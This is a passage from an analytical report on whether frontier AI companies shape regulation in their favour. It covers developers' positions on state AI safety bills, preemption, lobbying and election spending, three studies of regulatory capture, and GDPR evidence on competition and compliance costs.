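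Dropping the commission matches the Chamber's complaint, but the Chamber's point about expertise was reasonable, and legislators may simply have agreed with it. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and accepted the final one by 37 to 0. The working groups could matter more than the legislation's text, because the companies' own engineers will help define what a good audit is. Peltzman observed that industries often gain their influence when officials start running a system.

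Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI backed them hours before Newsom signed, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Trade associations were again less supportive. The software association BSA argued that policymakers should first decide where independent verification was necessary, and that the bill set few objective qualifications for verifiers.

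### What changed the developers' minds

The table sets the positions of the two developers with the fullest record beside the strength of each bill.

| Bill | Duties on the largest developers | Who is covered | Changes before the final text | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Take reasonable care, test, hire auditors | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Weakened | Cautiously favorable | Opposed |
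| SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow their own safety framework, report incidents | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Weakened; audits dropped | Supported | Preferred federal rules, welcomed the law after signing |
| RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Similar to SB 53, with a new oversight office | Same as SB 53 | Weakened; penalties cut | Supported | Supported |
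| SB 315 (2026) | Similar to SB 53, plus annual independent audits | Same as SB 53 | Audits kept despite trade groups' opposition | Supported | Supported |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | None; audits are voluntary | Auditors | Legal shield and commission removed from SB 813 | Supported | Supported just before signing |

Between 2024 and 2025, company support for regulation grew as the duties became lighter. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's reasonable-care standard and mostly made existing practices mandatory. This pattern would be expected if companies accept regulation only when it places little burden on them.

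SB 315 doesn't fit that explanation as well. It was stricter than the laws in California and New York, yet OpenAI supported it after declining to endorse California's SB 53 a year earlier. The two bills had the same revenue threshold, so limiting the law to the largest firms can't explain the change. OpenAI may have decided that an audit of its own framework would be cheap, especially since it already had to comply with two similar laws. It may also have wanted a common standard across states in case Congress did nothing. Its leaders may also have become more worried about the risks, as AI systems became much more capable over that year.

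The table has only five rows and two companies, too few to distinguish between these explanations. The direction of the later change is still informative, because developers that wanted the weakest possible law could have stayed silent and let the trade groups fight the audits. But neither company has yet had to choose whether to endorse a state law that would let officials block a model's release. A bill restoring the release ban that New York dropped would be a much better test.

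Meta's and Google's positions are harder to judge because a company can oppose a bill through a trade association without signing a letter itself, and the association's letter doesn't show which members wanted it. Their silence on a particular bill is therefore weak evidence of either support or opposition.

### Preemption as a shortcut

A company that dislikes several state laws can fight each one or persuade the federal government to override them all. A federal override could lead to rule-weakening capture even if every state legislature resisted the industry. States would lose the power to require audits or incident reports, so companies wouldn't have to win an argument about them.

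The most direct attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the vote shows that the federal government wasn't simply following the industry's wishes, at least once the question became public and governors of both parties had objected.

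In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, criticizing "50 discordant" state standards (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In 2026 the administration published a National Policy Framework that called on Congress to preempt state laws, including laws on "AI development". Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws possible prime targets for a challenge.

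Almost everyone in the industry has asked for a single federal rule, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the trade associations that oppose the state bills. The request on its own therefore reveals very little. Suppose that complying with the strictest state law costs a company S, and that dealing with different forms and deadlines in other states costs a further D. A federal law that replaces them all and costs F saves the company money if

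F < S + D

Suppose a company would spend $20 million to comply with the strictest state law and another $5 million to handle differences among state laws (invented figures). Replacing those laws with a federal one would save the company money if the federal law cost nothing to comply with, but also if it cost $24 million and was stricter than any state's. A company can therefore campaign against a patchwork of state laws whether it sincerely wants strong rules or wants none.

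A company may seek federal preemption to avoid the cost of duplicate state requirements or because it objects to the requirements themselves. The size of that cost can help distinguish the two motives. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois's law closely follows both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As the laws converge, duplication should cost less, so a company that keeps pressing for preemption when the states' requirements are nearly identical probably objects to the requirements. Its position on a federal minimum would be even more revealing, since a minimum guarantees some protection everywhere but lets states go further.

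Anthropic preferred federal rules but backed SB 53 because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (quoted in CalMatters). OpenAI moved toward this view. In April 2026 its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that the three states could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". Lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty.

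States also preempt local rules. SB 53 and SB 315 stop cities and counties from making their own rules on the same subject, and California added the clause in SB 53 to satisfy opponents. Few people object, partly because local governments rarely regulate AI models and partly because the state passed its own law. A federal law that replaced the state statutes with equally strong duties would be similar.

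OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on September 9, 2026, the day Newsom signed the auditing bills. Chris Lehane, its head of public affairs, wrote that new AI capabilities required "a new chapter for AI policy". He also promised that OpenAI would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", as Gizmodo quotes him.

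That goes further than the three federal bills OpenAI named when it opposed SB 1047. But a general call for regulation, like Sam Altman's in 2023, commits a company to very little until the company backs specific legislation.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor would also assess whether the developer's framework was adequate, which Illinois's auditors don't have to do. Endorsing this provision, and continuing to support it as the bill moved through Congress, would be much better evidence of a developer's intentions than a statement of principle. Agreement among the companies looks unlikely for now.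 Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's federal proposals of November 2026 met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Control of Congress changes in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed by then, and new committee leaders will decide which ones get a hearing. The change doesn't cancel the executive order, and the president can still veto a bill he considers too strict.

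### Lobbying and election money

Organizations that lobby Congress have to report their spending every quarter. Their reports identify the subjects and often the bills they lobbied on, but don't have to state whether the organization supported a bill or how much it spent on each one. A report that mentions preemption, for example, could come from a company trying to override state laws or from one trying to keep them.

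The totals can also mislead. In 2025 Meta spent several times as much on federal lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but it also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's online safety, so only part of its spending concerns frontier AI. Federal reports also leave out lobbying of the California, New York and Illinois legislatures, which wrote all the laws in the table.

Election spending is easier to interpret because a committee's advertisements show which candidates it wants to win or lose. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it announced plans to oppose Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, according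 to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Bores was running in a 2026 Democratic primary for Congress.

In February 2026, Anthropic funded the other side, announcing a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Donations to this kind of group don't necessarily become public, so the disclosed totals for the two sides are probably incomplete.

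OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret, because the company supported the RAISE Act while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a committee that wanted to defeat the act's sponsor. Brockman's donation is not company policy, and a person can accept an amended law while opposing the politician who wrote the stricter original. But a legislator considering the next AI bill might reasonably give more weight to the committee's money than to the company's endorsement.

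The campaign against Bores is also hard to explain as a defense of start-ups, because the revenue threshold in the final RAISE Act spares most companies in a venture capital portfolio from the law's heaviest duties. Andreessen Horowitz may fear that legislators will lower the threshold later, or that its most successful investments will grow past it. It may also think that any state regulation of models sets a bad precedent. Any of these would be a reason to campaign against the first sponsor to deter others.

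The effect of this spending is hard to isolate. A committee may spend most in races that are already close, so comparing spending with results would mix the effect of the money with the committee's choice of races. Primary voters also care about housing, health care and the candidates, and an attack by AI investors can help a candidate raise money and get noticed. Neither a win nor a loss for Bores could show how much the spending changed the vote, let alone how it affected AI law.

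The more important effect might be on legislators who decide not to sponsor a bill because they don't want to be the next target, which voting records wouldn't show. Evidence from Illinois suggests that this effect has limits. Legislators there passed a stricter law, without any votes against it in the House, months after Leading the Future had announced its campaign against Bores. They may have felt safe because almost all of their colleagues voted the same way. A researcher could look for the effect by interviewing legislators who considered sponsoring AI bills, or by comparing the number of such bills in places where the committee was and wasn't active.

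The spending shows that the industry isn't pursuing a single interest. The leading closed developer that asked for more regulation and a leading investor in AI start-ups are funding opposing political campaigns, and trade associations oppose bills that the two best-known developers support. This supports Coglianese, who criticizes Stigler's theory on the grounds that businesses often fight each other over regulation. It also means that total "industry" spending is nearly useless as a measure of pressure for weaker rules, since some of the money supports stronger ones.

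The public interest may not prevail even when companies oppose each other. Both campaigns depend on people who profit from AI, and neither is paying to halt its development. A pause advocate could fairly object that voters are hearing a well-funded argument about how to regulate the AI race, while almost nobody with comparable money argues for stopping it. Open-source developers without rich investors have a similar complaint, because Andreessen Horowitz will defend their freedom to publish models only as long as doing so suits its investments.

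## Interviews, coded news articles and public comments

Letters and amendments show what individual companies wanted from particular bills. Three research teams have looked for patterns across many companies and policies. Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts. Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded news articles (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026), and Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues traced the sources that businesses and others cite in comments on federal AI policy (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026).

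### The channels of influence

Wei and colleagues list 15 channels through which companies can influence policy, and Birhane and colleagues list 27 "mechanisms" in five categories. The table matches the two lists only roughly because the teams divided the subject differently.

| Route | Channels in Wei and colleagues | Closest mechanisms in Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with officials directly | Advocacy, procedural obstruction | Lobbying, private meetings, direct involvement in rulemaking |
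| Changing officials' incentives | Donations and gifts, private threats, revolving door | Political contributions, economic threats against governments, bribery, revolving door, officials' stakes in companies |
| Shaping what officials know | Agenda-setting, information management, information overload | Hyping technology, playing down harms, speculative studies, governments adopting industry's framing, presenting private interests as public ones |
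| Shared culture | Group identity, relationship networks, status | None |
| Working through others | Influence on academics, the media, private regulators and public opinion | Funding research, sponsoring events, public campaigns, playing the victim, ethics washing, recruiting small firms to oppose a policy, setting standards in consortia |
| Market power and evading the law | None | Disregarding or misinterpreting laws, relocating work, exploiting weak jurisdictions, retaliation, setting standards through monopoly, economic threats against competitors |

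Agenda-setting means steering policymakers toward some problems and away from others. Information management means releasing favorable facts and withholding unfavorable ones. Information overload means sending officials more material than they can assess. The revolving door is the movement of staff between government and industry.

The last row greatly affects the results. A company can break copyright law without trying to influence any policymaker. The violation is capture only if the company's influence also changed the law or stopped officials from enforcing it.

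### What the experts feared in early 2024

Kevin Wei held the 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. One was a group interview, so he spoke to slightly more than 17 people. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with people at European or British organizations.

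The team found these experts through their employers, published lists, web searches and personal referrals, and sought a range of views. It did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. This kept the companies from describing their own influence favorably, but it also meant that all the claims about their motives came from outsiders.

Wei asked the interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted. He then showed them a table of channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two of his co-authors coded the transcripts independently, and he and the remaining co-author settled any disagreements. Wei and colleagues describe the coders' agreement as very high but give no figure.

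Experts named agenda-setting as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture (industry influence on researchers) in 10 and information management in 9. Status (such as deference to famous executives or technical experts) and influence on the media each came up in 7. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time, and only one discussed information overload.

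These numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up and don't measure how much it changed policy. The table may have prompted people to mention channels they would otherwise have forgotten. People who work at universities and think tanks can easily notice industry arguments and research funding, but would rarely witness a private threat.

The examples are more informative than the counts. Interviewees said companies had warned officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. The former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics. A think tank executive worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's were setting the agenda for regulation, an argument that Yew and Judge later developed. Wei and colleagues add that such policies can often be beneficial.

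Another interviewee pointed out that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The sequence looks suspicious, but Microsoft was important enough in AI that it might have had two seats anyway.

Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and at least two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet managed to commercialize their products, so they had no market position to protect. That is no longer true, since Anthropic alone now takes in billions of dollars a year. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a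 good reply to the complaint about compliance costs, but not to the one about open weights.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture had occurred, partly because people disagree about what the policy should achieve.

The interviews predate all the laws on frontier developers now in force, so the experts were mostly predicting what companies would do once legislatures proposed binding rules. Some of their answers were soon out of date. For example, no expert thought companies were trying to influence the design of regulatory agencies, but that July Anthropic asked California to drop the new regulator proposed in SB 1047.

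The former congressional staffer made a better prediction, that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to operate "at that level". Anthropic's later support for SB 53 fits this prediction. Other interviewees thought some companies might sincerely support safety rules, which would explain Anthropic's position equally well.

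### What 249 instances of capture mean

Birhane and colleagues developed their list during more than ten months of weekly meetings about news on AI regulation, then applied it to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection, deliberately limited to stories about capture, that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, covering the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

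The team found 249 instances of its mechanisms, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters reports. Only 11 articles contained none, all of them from Reuters, so 85 percent of the Reuters reports contained at least one. That sounds like evidence that the industry has captured its regulators almost everywhere.

But the result depends heavily on which articles the team chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The forum's members had collected stories about lobbying, while a wire report on a summit may not mention it even when companies are lobbying.

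The team's filter for Reuters headlines also favored certain subjects. It kept headlines with words such as "antitrust", "regulation" or "CEO", or the names of companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic and Mistral were not on the list, though critics have accused both of seeking favorable rules, so a story about either could enter the sample only if its headline contained another listed term.

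The definition of capture matters even more. Its list includes exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining publicly about unfair rules, whether or not any policy changes. It also includes governments "adopting industry framing", so a minister's claim that a rule would make the country less competitive can count as capture even if no lobbyist suggested it. The claim might also be right, but the coding form has no category for industry influence that improves a rule.

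Applying the list required much judgment. Two researchers read each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44 and on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This probably removed some simple mistakes, but another team using the same list could well have reached a very different total.

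Birhane and colleagues also recorded what they call narratives, the arguments people used to justify the conduct. They found 11 kinds of narrative across 49 articles. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest came next, then appeals to competitiveness, in 12 articles.

None of the 11 is an argument for stricter rules, which fits the fear that industry weakens regulation. But the method would have had trouble detecting a company that sought strict rules to hurt its rivals, because no mechanism on the list describes that strategy. Sam Altman's call for licensing, for example, might have counted as lobbying, or as "ethics washing" if the coders thought it insincere. Neither label would show whether he was trying to make the law stricter or weaker.

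Birhane and colleagues write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and doesn't show how the mechanisms affected regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their public summary, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, gives the total of 249 and describes all 100 articles as coming from around the four events, although the team selected only the 75 Reuters reports that way. The list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but the total is weak evidence of how often companies get the policies they want.

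### Who brings evidence to regulators

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially open to capture, citing Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which points to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and companies that know more than their regulators.

An agency may spend a year writing a rule about models that companies replace every few months, and it may have to ask those companies what has changed. Only the developer knows how an unreleased model performed in its internal tests. These are plausible reasons to think regulators are vulnerable to capture, but they don't show what companies have done.

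Tran and colleagues examined one way companies could exploit such an advantage. When a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it usually opens a public file, called a docket, where anyone can submit comments. If companies used their comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, those comments should contain more of it than other people's.

The team collected comments from 40 dockets on AI at 10 agencies, choosing only dockets that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. It removed comments shorter than two pages, near-duplicates from mass campaigns and some other files, which reduced the set from almost 13,700 comments to 2,664. Most of the short comments came from individuals, so the results describe organized participants better than ordinary citizens.

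A language model then extracted the citations from each comment. When the researchers tested it on 101 comments they had labeled by hand, it found more than 80 percent of the citations. They sorted the 26,540 extracted citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared commenters, controlling for comment length. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one a business cited.

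| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization, and most of those sources were websites. Their trade associations cited far more law, perhaps because companies leave legal arguments to them. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow industry to capture regulators through information.

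Tran and colleagues go further and call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen regulators' choices, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. The citation counts don't establish this, because an advocacy group can cite fifty papers that all support its position. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their sources.

The figures on self-citation also make the contrast less clear. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55 percent of all citations to their own organization's work. Universities cited their own research much more often than businesses did, in 40 percent of the research works they cited compared with 16 percent, although Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses do so most often. But about 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that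 had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

Companies can have an information advantage even if their comments cite few sources, because their most valuable information often cannot be cited. If a developer tells an agency that its internal tests found no dangerous capabilities, there may be no published source to cite, and the agency may have to take the company's word for it. The experts Wei interviewed worried that companies withhold what they know, and counting the sources in a comment can't detect such omissions.

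The study is also broader than the dispute over frontier AI. Its business category covers any company that commented, so it may include a bank or a hospital chain as well as OpenAI. The dockets belong to federal agencies, whereas state legislatures and the EU wrote the binding laws on frontier developers. The table for one of the main statistical models also lists only 26 dockets, so it is less certain how many of the 40 contributed to the results.

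### Where the methods agree

The interviews record influence as experts perceive it, the news study records it as journalists report it, and the comment study covers the evidence regulators receive through one public procedure. The interviews and the news study both suggest that companies influence policy largely by shaping how people think about AI. Agenda-setting was the channel experts mentioned most, and mechanisms that shape public discussion were among the most common in the articles. The influence described in both the interviews and the articles was mostly pressure for weaker rules.

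Only one interviewed expert raised information overload, and Tran and colleagues likewise found no sign in their comment study that businesses flood regulators with technical sources.

The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Birhane and colleagues drew on earlier studies of capture, including Wei's, for their list, and Tran and colleagues cite both teams. If the original categories overemphasized public argument and underemphasized private deals, the later work could have the same flaw.

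Experts called advocacy important in 13 of 17 interviews, but lobbying appeared in only about two of the 75 Reuters reports. The likely reason is that experts hear about dinners and private meetings that a reporter covering a summit doesn't, so neither number measures how much lobbying took place.

Transcripts avoid some of this problem because they record what people told legislators. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach coded 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, the series in which Altman proposed licensing. She looked for the assumptions about AI that dominated the discussion. This method can show that senators and executives spoke about AI in the same way, but not whether the senators learned to do so from the executives.

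None of these methods shows what policy would have been without lobbying. Wei's interviewees had to imagine that policy. Birhane and colleagues have no comparison group of policies that industry did not try to influence. Tran and colleagues could not test the effect of comments because many of the dockets have not yet led to a regulation.

Comparing a proposed rule with the final one would measure influence more accurately. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules on all subjects from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love explains this as a way to defend their rules in court. A researcher who treated every mention of a company's comment as a sign of influence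 would therefore greatly overestimate the company's influence.

In a stronger test, companies would lose access for a reason unrelated to the rule, such as a new ethics law that suddenly bars former officials from lobbying their old agency. If the drafts those lobbyists had been working on then became stricter, while similar drafts at other agencies did not, that would be fairly good evidence that the lobbying had kept the drafts weak.

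## Compliance costs and what earlier regulation did to competition

Researchers can test whether a rule entrenched incumbents by finding out how it changed the market, without needing to know what any company wanted.

The difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the rule. Economists usually compare a market that the rule covers with a similar one that it doesn't:

effect = change in the covered market − change in the uncovered market

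If investment in start-ups falls by 30 percent in a region with a new law and by 10 percent in a similar region without one, the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 20 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if investment would have changed by the same percentage in both regions without the law. When a rule applies only to firms above a certain size, researchers can instead compare firms on either side of the threshold, or check whether unusually many firms stop growing just below it.

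Neither method works well yet for frontier AI, because there are too few developers and the laws are too new. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organizations use personal data about people in the EU. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

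### Websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

Most websites rely on outside vendors for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used software that visited more than 27,000 popular websites, posing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They scanned the sites just before the GDPR deadline and 13 more times by early December 2018. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 percent.

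The team measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. It rose 17 percent among all web vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent in advertising, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen slightly.

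These are large changes from a low base. American regulators at the time considered a market highly concentrated if it scored above 2,500. The advertising figure is low because most sites use several advertising vendors at once. The study measures how many websites each vendor reached, not its prices or revenue.

By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about their original levels, though advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to add vendors again, or the industry's normal growth may have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues can't tell which, because they scanned the sites only once before the deadline and had no group of websites that the law clearly left unaffected. They therefore trust the one-week result most, but a change over one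 week is weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), makes the strongest claim about small firms. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of available apps fell by about a third in a year, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47 percent.

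The apps that left had accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, so most users probably didn't miss them. The fall in new apps may have mattered more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how users choose between apps to estimate that the benefit to consumers would eventually fall by 32 percent. If apps are much closer substitutes than they estimated, the loss is about 13 percent.

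Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that many of the apps disappeared because Google removed them, not because of the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated ones. Google's store lost about 600,000 apps between late March and the end of April 2018, before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

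Google was also removing apps that broke its own privacy rules, which is a strong objection to the figure for departures. Either the GDPR or Google's removals could explain why apps that requested sensitive data left at almost twice the rate of those that didn't. The comparison between countries doesn't separate the two explanations either. Over the following year, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did between 38 and 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide cleanup by Google would produce the same pattern.

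The evidence on new apps is better. Janßen and colleagues found that entry to Apple's store had also fallen by about half by late 2018, which Google's policies can't easily explain. In their 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are self-reported, but they describe developers' own decisions rather than removals by Google.

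### Investment in European start-ups

Another team had a more natural comparison group, ventures in the United States. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarizes the study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, who used two databases of venture investments from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals in EU ventures fell by 26 percent relative to the United States. The fall was about 30 percent for ventures up to three years old and 31 percent for those that relied more on data. The effects were largest in the first six months, though some persisted for the next six.

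A relative fall can exaggerate the damage if investors move their money from one region to the other. Suppose each region has 100 deals and ten move from the EU to the United States. The EU has lost 10 percent of its deals, but its 90 deals are now 18 percent below the United States' 110. Jia, Jin and Wagman found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world outside the United States, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

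*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on data through 2019, found that the decline came mainly from American investors. EU deals led by US investors fell by about 21 percent relative to deals in US ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 13 percent, but this was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European partner. Jia and colleagues suggest that a nearby partner can better judge whether a start-up complies with the law. If so, part of the harm came from investors' uncertainty rather than the cost of compliance.

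The investment studies measure only the money going to new companies, so they don't show that established ones gained market share. Other research has found smaller effects. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2022) studied 1,084 online firms and found small early reductions in page views and revenue from visitors who arrived through display ads or marketing emails. The literature review *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* concludes that most studies have found harm to firms. It also reports some improvements in privacy, so even clear evidence of entrenchment wouldn't prove that the law harmed the public overall.

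### What carries over to AI

The GDPR covered firms of nearly every size, and a student with one app had to comply just as Google did. Most of the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the disappearance of hobbyists' apps under the GDPR is poor evidence about the effects of those laws. The EU AI Act is closer to the GDPR, because every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under it, but few small firms train such models.

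The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many firms sold or needed. In the German survey, 38 percent of developers who relied on advertising said their new way of earning money under the GDPR brought in less. A duty to publish a safety framework adds to an AI developer's costs but doesn't stop it from selling its product.

The effect of uncertainty is more likely to carry over to frontier AI regulation. Jia told INFORMS that investors may have hesitated because nobody knew what regulators would accept as compliance. The "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047 could have caused the same hesitation. SB 53 is less likely to deter investors from backing newcomers, because it lets developers write their own frameworks.

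Customers may also behave similarly. Websites could have kept Google because its products were better, but Johnson and colleagues also suggest that a large vendor may seem legally safer. A bank choosing an AI model could reason the same way. From 2028 the largest developers will have an independent audit to show the bank, while a smaller rival that Illinois exempts will not, so the exemption could lose the rival customers even though it saves money. California's voluntary auditors might help, although a small developer would have to spread the fee over far fewer sales.

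The timing of the GDPR's effects also suggests that early studies of the AI Act could mislead. The Commission gained its power to fine model providers in August 2026. A study of the first few weeks after that could measure a panic that soon passes, or miss an effect that appears only after the first large fine.

### What compliance might cost

Little data exists on what companies have spent on compliance, because only one of the three state laws, California's, is in force so far. For now, an estimate has to start from the work the laws require, mostly writing and updating a framework, summarizing risk assessments, reporting incidents and dealing with auditors.

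Suppose a developer employs ten people for this at $500,000 each, including overheads, for a total of $5 million a year. The earlier invented example used a much higher figure of $20 million, which would pay for 30 people and a $5 million audit. Neither figure comes from a company's accounts, but together they allow a rough comparison with training budgets.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as American regulators approve aircraft designs, estimates that the most expensive models of 2024 cost around $100 million to train and projects that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. The table applies these figures to a frontier developer with $7 billion in revenue, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in October 2025, and to a firm just above the $500 million threshold.

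| Assumed yearly compliance cost | Frontier developer: share of a $1 billion training run | Frontier developer: share of revenue | Firm just above threshold: share of a $100 million training run | Firm just above threshold: share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.5% | 0.07% | 5% | 1% |
| $20 million | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 4% |

The $20 million is 2 percent of what the frontier developer spends on one training run, so it is unlikely to affect the developer's plans. It is 20 percent of what the smaller firm spends, so that firm might train a somewhat smaller model or run fewer experiments. Open-source critics are right that the burden is unequal, but a firm that can raise $100 million for a model can probably raise another $5 million for compliance.

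The table may understate the inequality, because the leading developers already spend much of the $5 million on their existing frameworks. A firm that had no framework before the law has to pay the whole amount to comply.

The size of a law's penalties also limits how much it can entrench incumbents. A company that cares only about money won't spend $20 million to avoid a $1 million fine, unless it expects many violations or serious damage to its reputation. Under the GDPR's formula, the maximum fine would be $280 million for a company with $7 billion in annual revenue, and €20 million for one with €10 million, or twice its revenue, though regulators can impose much less. California's low penalties make its law weaker as a safety measure but also less dangerous to small competitors.

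Delay could cost far more than paying staff. If a new model would raise the frontier developer's sales by 10 percent, each month of waiting for permission to release it would cost about $58 million in lost revenue. The developer could keep selling its older models in the meantime, but a newcomer whose only model was awaiting permission would have nothing to sell.

None of the state laws requires permission, but *Certified Safe* would require it before training and again before release. It lists the burden on innovation as one of five major challenges for its plan, and it cites Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as public supporters of this kind of regulation. Open-source advocates who worry about entrenching today's leaders have a much stronger case against mandatory approval than against a disclosure law.

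### How thresholds age

A compute threshold becomes easier to reach as computing gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* reports that the computation used in training grew more than fourfold a year, while spending doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing one by the other suggests that a dollar bought roughly 1.6 times as much training computation each year. The cost of reaching a fixed threshold would then be

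cost after t years = starting cost ÷ 1.6ᵗ

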